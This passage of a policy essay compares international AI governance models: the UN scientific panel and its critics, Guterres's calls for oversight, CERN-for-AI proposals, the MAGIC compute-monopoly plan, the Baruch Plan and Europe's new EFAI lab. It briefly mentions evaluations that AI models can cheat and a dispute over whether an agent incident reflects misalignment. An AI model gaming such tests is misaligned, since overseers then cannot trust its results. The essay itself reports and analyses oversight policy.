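Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised a more practical difficulty, which is that companies control much of the data on digital technologies, whereas climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms. Their proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology was meant to have enough leverage to persuade companies to share their data. The UN panel has no power to demand data, and its own findings support the objection. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts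 mainly see the test data that developers choose to show them. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel criticizes developers for assessing themselves but then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel can use information that does come out. Its first brief drew on an August investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into the Hugging Face incident, but the panel could not assess an incident that a company kept secret.

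Ho and colleagues feared that the Commission on Frontier AI, their proposed version of the IPCC, would struggle to study future risks and could become politicized. Governments cannot rewrite the UN panel's findings as they can an IPCC summary, so the panel has avoided the most obvious form of interference, but others remain possible. States decided in advance that it would not study military AI. Four of its members hold primary positions at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for its work. The July critics found no evidence of capture, but they asked how much each donor gave and on what terms, and called for each member to declare their interests publicly. The IPCC keeps such declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

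So far the open political dispute has been over who is to blame. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, and considers this attempt at neutrality political. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the September brief on similar grounds. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what their developers had set them up to do, and that the panel should have focused on the company's liability.

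This is only partly fair. The panel said the immediate lesson of the incident concerned overlooked cybersecurity practices, and it discussed liability in court, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. But whether a panel describes an incident as a flaw in the technology or as negligence by a firm affects who has to pay and what regulators do next, so it still influences policy even when it avoids prescribing it.

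### From shared evidence to binding rules

The IPCC is a mixed precedent. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992, which set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialized countries, but the United States never ratified it. The scientific evidence helped bring governments into negotiations and gave them a common starting point, but it could not make a powerful state accept limits it did not want.

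The UN has tried to link evidence more closely to negotiation by pairing the panel with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies and researchers first met for it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. Guterres asked countries there to adopt a pledge requiring developers to show that their systems were safe for children. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres also announced that more than 20 countries backed a network to help others build AI capacity. The Dialogue is a forum for discussing rules, but it has no authority to impose them.

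Guterres went further at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, calling on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested they begin with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither the call nor the initiative requires anyone to submit to oversight.

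The next day, according to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council that he wanted states to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks. The panel is well suited to part of this work. It can compare tests, identify those that models can cheat, and explain results to countries without their own experts. But it has found that current evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Overseers would need better methods, a measurable requirement and access to the models, and a panel that synthesizes existing research cannot provide these.

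The political obstacles are larger. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. In September, American technology executives had agreed with President Trump on a voluntary safety code. The United States and China can also ignore the panel's findings without going back on their word, because no government has approved them. That would be harder with an IPCC summary, which governments approve.

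Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the deadline he set will arrive under his successor, whom member states had not yet chosen when he spoke. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year he allowed.

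## A joint laboratory on the CERN model and the MAGIC consortium

The UN panel can only assess research that others have done, and private firms hold most of the models it would need to study. A joint laboratory could train and test its own models. Proposals for one usually use CERN's name, but MAGIC, the most far-reaching of them, would work very differently from CERN.

### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN in the early 1950s to build accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

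Each CERN member state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote there, however much it pays. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority and admits new members only by unanimous decision. Every three years it sets contributions according to each country's average net national income. Members pay only for the programmes they join, and a state that falls too far behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

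In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) attributes much of CERN's success to its members concentrating their resources. Several mothballed national physics laboratories and sent the money and people to CERN, with no guarantee that CERN would spend a fair share in their own countries. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries now work on its experiments. The United States tried to build a rival accelerator, but in 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for it, while CERN was working on a similar machine at nearly one-eighth of the cost.

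### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Some people who call for a CERN for AI want a safety laboratory, which would study how to make AI reliable without trying to build the strongest systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for one since 2017. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, he endorses the view of Yoshua Bengio and others that some safety problems need research breakthroughs and will not go away as AI becomes more capable. Ho and colleagues also proposed a safety laboratory, the AI Safety Project. Unlike CERN, it would include companies and civil society groups as well as governments, which makes sense when companies own the models.

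Others want an open research facility. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has promoted the idea since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research that companies could later turn into products. According to *International AI Institutions*, Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wants collaborators to share data and knowledge freely. LAION, a non-profit group that supports open AI research, wants a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. These plans are the closest to the real CERN, but their openness would also spread any dangerous discoveries.

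A more ambitious version would build frontier AI itself. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging the leading developers' efforts into a single project that would be highly secure, safe and transparent. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory that would give top researchers autonomy and ample resources to build AI that people can trust. Unlike Brundage's proposal, it also aims to revive Europe's technology sector. A new European laboratory would add a competitor to the AI race, whereas merging the leading developers' efforts could slow the race but would be much harder to arrange.

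### How MAGIC would work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international project the sole right to train AI above a compute threshold. Miotti had at first called this project the Multilateral AGI Consortium. The paper suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which about 320 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform in 90 days. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much compute to train GPT-4, released seven months before the paper.

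Governments that joined would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the threshold, and would verify one another's enforcement. In the longer term they would track advanced chips in a directory. They would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. They would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. In one variant, national regulators would audit training runs above a lower threshold, and runs above a higher one would be illegal by default.

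MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones. It would look for designs that researchers could understand and whose abilities had firm limits, and would move on to more capable models only after proving that these were safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far that such designs work.

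The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Researchers would know only their own part of the work and would have to accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and people who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China.

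Any state could join the treaty, but joining would not give it access to the most sensitive research. MAGIC would share results with members after checking that they were safe to release. The first results would probably be scientific advances from narrow systems, for example in medicine. If MAGIC later managed to build controllable general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains. MAGIC would have to be careful even with safety research, because a method that lets a small model perform as well as a large one could make the largest models more dangerous if it leaked.

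Companies could continue to build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans or detect fraud. Miotti restated the plan with Akash Wasil the same month in *Taking control* (2023), which calls MAGIC "the world's only artificial general intelligence project" and says it would be under democratic oversight.

### The Baruch Plan and Dewey's project

The idea of an international monopoly on a dangerous technology is much older than MAGIC. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity that could lead to weapons. It would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto its punishment for breaking the rules.

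The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council did not adopt it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Daniel Dewey applied the same idea to AI years before MAGIC. *International AI Institutions* reports that he suggested a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, but conceded that it might be politically intractable. Hausenloy and colleagues add a specific limit and a way to enforce it, but deliberately leave political feasibility aside.

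MAGIC would have the same sequencing problem as the Baruch Plan. The United States would have to stop its own companies before it could be sure China had no secret project, and China would have to accept a limit while it was behind. There is also more to give up now than in 2023. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, a threshold ten times MAGIC's limit. A treaty would have to settle what happens to such models, many of which anyone can download.

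### Why MAGIC is not a larger CERN

| | CERN | Atomic Development Authority | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Basic research in particle physics | Control and development of nuclear energy | Safe development of advanced AI |
| May others do the same work? | Yes | Not if it could lead to weapons | Not above the compute threshold |
| Results | Published | Peaceful uses shared | Shared with members after safety checks |
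| Enforcement against outsiders | None | Inspections, and penalties without a veto | Mutual verification and export controls on chips |
| Outcome | In operation since 1954 | Never adopted | Proposal |

CERN can operate while others do physics elsewhere. A country that leaves loses its place in the laboratory but may build its own accelerator. MAGIC would fail if a single capable state or company kept developing advanced AI in secret, so it would need inspectors like the IAEA's as well as scientists. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare MAGIC's verification to the proposals for an IAEA for AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has likewise called for both a CERN for AGI and an equivalent of the IAEA.

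MAGIC's inspectors would have a harder job than most because the limit is so low. The 320 chips needed for a 90-day run draw about a hundredth of the power of a cluster built to reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time, which makes them much easier to hide. Governments could raise the limit to make cheating easier to detect, but that would allow models that MAGIC is supposed to prevent.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments would not need new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. This is reasonable for a start-up that rents its chips. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

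Secrecy also removes one of CERN's safeguards, which is that physicists anywhere can check its published results for mistakes. If MAGIC announced that a system was safe, outsiders would have to take its word for it. Member states could send their own experts to check, but each additional person with access would increase the risk of leaks.

### Whether governments would pool their research

Frazier doubts that governments could found even an ordinary CERN for AI. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbours with shared values, and they acted soon after the Second World War, when enthusiasm for international institutions was probably at its height. They agreed on what to study, and the research had little military or commercial use. An AI laboratory would need many more countries, as well as companies. Its members might disagree about whether it should only test other people's models or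 also develop ways to make them safer. South Korea, France and the United States have all announced ambitions to lead in AI, and Frazier expects governments to hold back more resources than CERN's founders did.

The CERN convention lets a member withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. This exception does little harm in particle physics, but in a joint AI laboratory it could cover almost all the important information.

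Frazier therefore prefers a body like the IPCC, which costs less and lets experts stay where they are. It would still need steadier funding than the IPCC, which relies on voluntary contributions from about 25 countries. In 2017 the Trump administration withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the IPCC's annual operating expenses. The UN has since created a scientific panel but no global laboratory, which supports Frazier's view of what is feasible. However, Frazier also wants more research into AI's risks, because companies have little commercial reason to do it, and a panel, unlike a laboratory, would not do that research.

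CERN started with only twelve members, so a small group of countries could open a research facility or a safety laboratory without waiting for everyone else. A small membership would not be enough for MAGIC, which has to bind every country that could build advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few others would first impose national moratoriums and then turn them into a treaty. Those countries would give up their lead in the hope that their rivals would follow.

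Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, under which the world phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes that did much the same job, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues concede that their safer AI designs could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power. Governments and companies would give up far more than the chemical industry did, to avert a danger that is harder to measure.

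### Risks of putting the work in one place

Kaushik and Korda, in *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons and oppose a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The original project had a single goal, whereas "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it, according to *International AI Institutions*.

This is a good argument against relying on one method, but a shared laboratory can use several. Two separate teams at CERN, using different detectors, found the Higgs boson in 2012, and each result supported the other. An AI laboratory could give rival teams access to the same chips and models. This would be harder under MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories,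 with some loss of security and control.

Ho and colleagues worried that a safety laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier AI. Those companies would have fewer people to spot problems before release. The laboratory could reduce the loss by borrowing researchers for a year or two, or by letting them keep their jobs while they work there, as most physicists who use CERN do. Under MAGIC, the loss would matter less if the moratorium held, because companies would no longer be developing the most advanced systems.

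Theft is a bigger problem for MAGIC. Ho and colleagues suggest dividing up sensitive information, restricting access to models and reviewing research before publication, and MAGIC would do all of this more strictly. Guarding one site is easier than guarding a dozen companies, but a spy who got in would have access to the most valuable models in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big organization can keep a secret. The project kept its secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets still needed years to build one, whereas a thief with the right chips could run a stolen AI model almost immediately.

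Even if nobody stole anything, whoever ran MAGIC would control the most powerful AI in the world and have no competitors. *International AI Institutions* summarizes the argument of the critic Howard, who fears that any central control over frontier AI would have illiberal effects and benefit the companies that are already powerful. MAGIC would take that power from companies and give it to governments. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight, but it would be difficult to decide how many votes each country gets. If every country had one, as at CERN, small countries could outvote the United States and China, and neither would be likely to join. If those two dominated the voting, every other country would have given up the right to build advanced AI in return for little influence over it.

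Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar offered a compromise in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system. Votes depended on investment, which at first gave the United States a majority, but its share fell as other countries invested more. MacAskill and Hadshar consider this a better fit than CERN or the Manhattan Project because they expect the uses of AGI to be mainly commercial. The United States would find such terms easier to accept than one vote per country, but China probably would not. The Soviet Union set a discouraging precedent by staying out of Intelsat and founding a rival network with its allies in 1971. Belfield's American-led partnership has the same weakness.

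### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 a group of European governments announced a more modest joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission, according to the French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment. The non-profit laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

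Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). If both figures are right, at least €200 million must come from other sources. The larger sum is less than CERN spends in a year.

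The governments' main contribution is computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts this at 100 million chip-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. LAION wanted almost nine times as many. If the chips were H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough for one training run at the 10²⁶ threshold, with little left over for experiments.

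EFAI meets some of Frazier's conditions, since its founders are a small group of neighbours with a common purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had previously called for a CERN for AI, as CFG points out. The Élysée presents EFAI as a way to advance "sovereign" European research, and Telecompaper describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. These aims differ from those Marcus and Miotti had in mind. EFAI will be an open research facility for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, rather than a safety laboratory.

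President Macron closed the Paris conference by saying Europeans had to accelerate and could win the AI race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. MAGIC's supporters want to stop that race with a moratorium. If it were in force, EFAI's chips could reach the legal limit for a model in about two and a half days.
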